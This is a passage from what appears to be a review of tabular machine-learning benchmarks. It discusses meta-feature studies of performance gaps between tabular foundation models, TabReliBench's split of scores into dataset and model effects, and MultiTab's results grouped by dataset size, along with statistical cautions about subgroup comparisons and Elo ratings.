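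In *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) tested whether hundreds of dataset properties were related to performance gaps between models on 51 datasets. If 300 unrelated properties were each tested at the 5% level, about 15 would appear to matter by chance. After correcting for this, Herre and colleagues found no property that was reliably associated with the gap between neural networks and trees. They found one for the gap between pretrained and other models, but it didn't help predict which would win on a dataset left out of the analysis. The only useful result was that TabICLv2 did better relative to TabPFN-2.6, another pretrained model, on tables whose columns largely repeat one another's information.

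Herre and colleagues couldn't tell whether the properties really explain little or whether 51 datasets are too few. TabReliBench addresses part of this with its 160 classification and 81 regression datasets. Zhao and colleagues split each score into an overall average μ, a dataset effect a, a model effect b, and a remainder c for that particular combination:

$$A_{dm}=\mu+a_d+b_m+c_{dm}$$

The accuracy of pretrained models varied mostly with the dataset. The models tended to do well or badly on the same tables and differed little on average. Measured properties of a dataset could partly predict how well pretrained models would do overall, but were almost no help in predicting which one would do best. Even about 160 datasets didn't yield a rule for choosing between these models.

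TabReliBench is larger than TabArena, but it includes any OpenML task that its sampling procedure can handle. It therefore probably contains some of the duplicates and unsuitable tasks that TabArena's curators removed by hand. Herre and colleagues describe the same trade-off between careful evaluation and the number of datasets.

### Reporting by type of data

Lee, Eo and colleagues (2025) argue in *MultiTab* that a single average hides when each model does well. They ran 13 models on 196 datasets and sorted the datasets into 24 groups by properties such as size, share of categorical columns and class balance. The scores below are normalised errors (lower is better).

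| Model | All 196 datasets | Under 1,000 rows (62) | Over 10,000 rows (68) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernNCA (network that compares similar rows) | 0.240 | 0.313 | 0.234 |
| XGBoost | 0.261 | 0.320 | 0.211 |
| FT-Transformer | 0.274 | 0.278 | 0.261 |
| Random forest | 0.415 | 0.327 | 0.536 |

ModernNCA, the overall winner, came fourth on small datasets, where most of the models had overlapping intervals. The paper concludes that boosted trees excel on small datasets, but FT-Transformer had the lowest average error there, and because of the overlap the data don't support singling out either one. The random forest was close to the leaders on small datasets and far behind on large ones, a difference that its overall score of 0.415 doesn't show. These models are older than the current pretrained ones, so the case for grouping results by dataset size matters more than the ranking.

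Grouping datasets can also show why a design works. On tables with mostly categorical columns, an MLP with a learned representation for each category scored 0.290, while a plain MLP scored 0.397. On tables with few categorical columns, the two scored almost the same (0.366 and 0.376).

Grouped results need the same scepticism as overall ones. CatBoost came last in both classification groups but first in regression. Lee and colleagues tuned the classifiers for accuracy but scored them by log loss, while in regression they used the same measure for tuning and scoring. The mismatch may have hurt CatBoost more than the other models. With 24 groups, some methods will also come first by chance. The groups overlap too, as in BeyondArena. For example, tables with few rows tend to have many columns per row.

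Small groups are also imprecise. If the noise and the true variation are both 3 points, the smallest average gap that BeyondArena's 52 tiny datasets can reliably reveal is about 1.6 points. Dividing them into four groups of 13 would raise that minimum to 3.3 points within each group. A claim about small medical tables still needs its own group, but the researcher should define the groups beforehand and keep them few.

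*Beyond IID* recommends Elo when researchers have no specific preference, but accepts other measures that fit the question better. BeyondArena assigns 1,000 points to a default XGBoost, while TabArena assigns 1,000 to a default random forest, so a rating of 1,200 means something different on each. For a given size class, a more useful report would give the number of datasets, the average gap in points with an interval from resampling whole datasets, the number of wins, ties and losses, and the worst loss. A hospital could then see the average gain it could expect and how badly the model might do on a table like its own.
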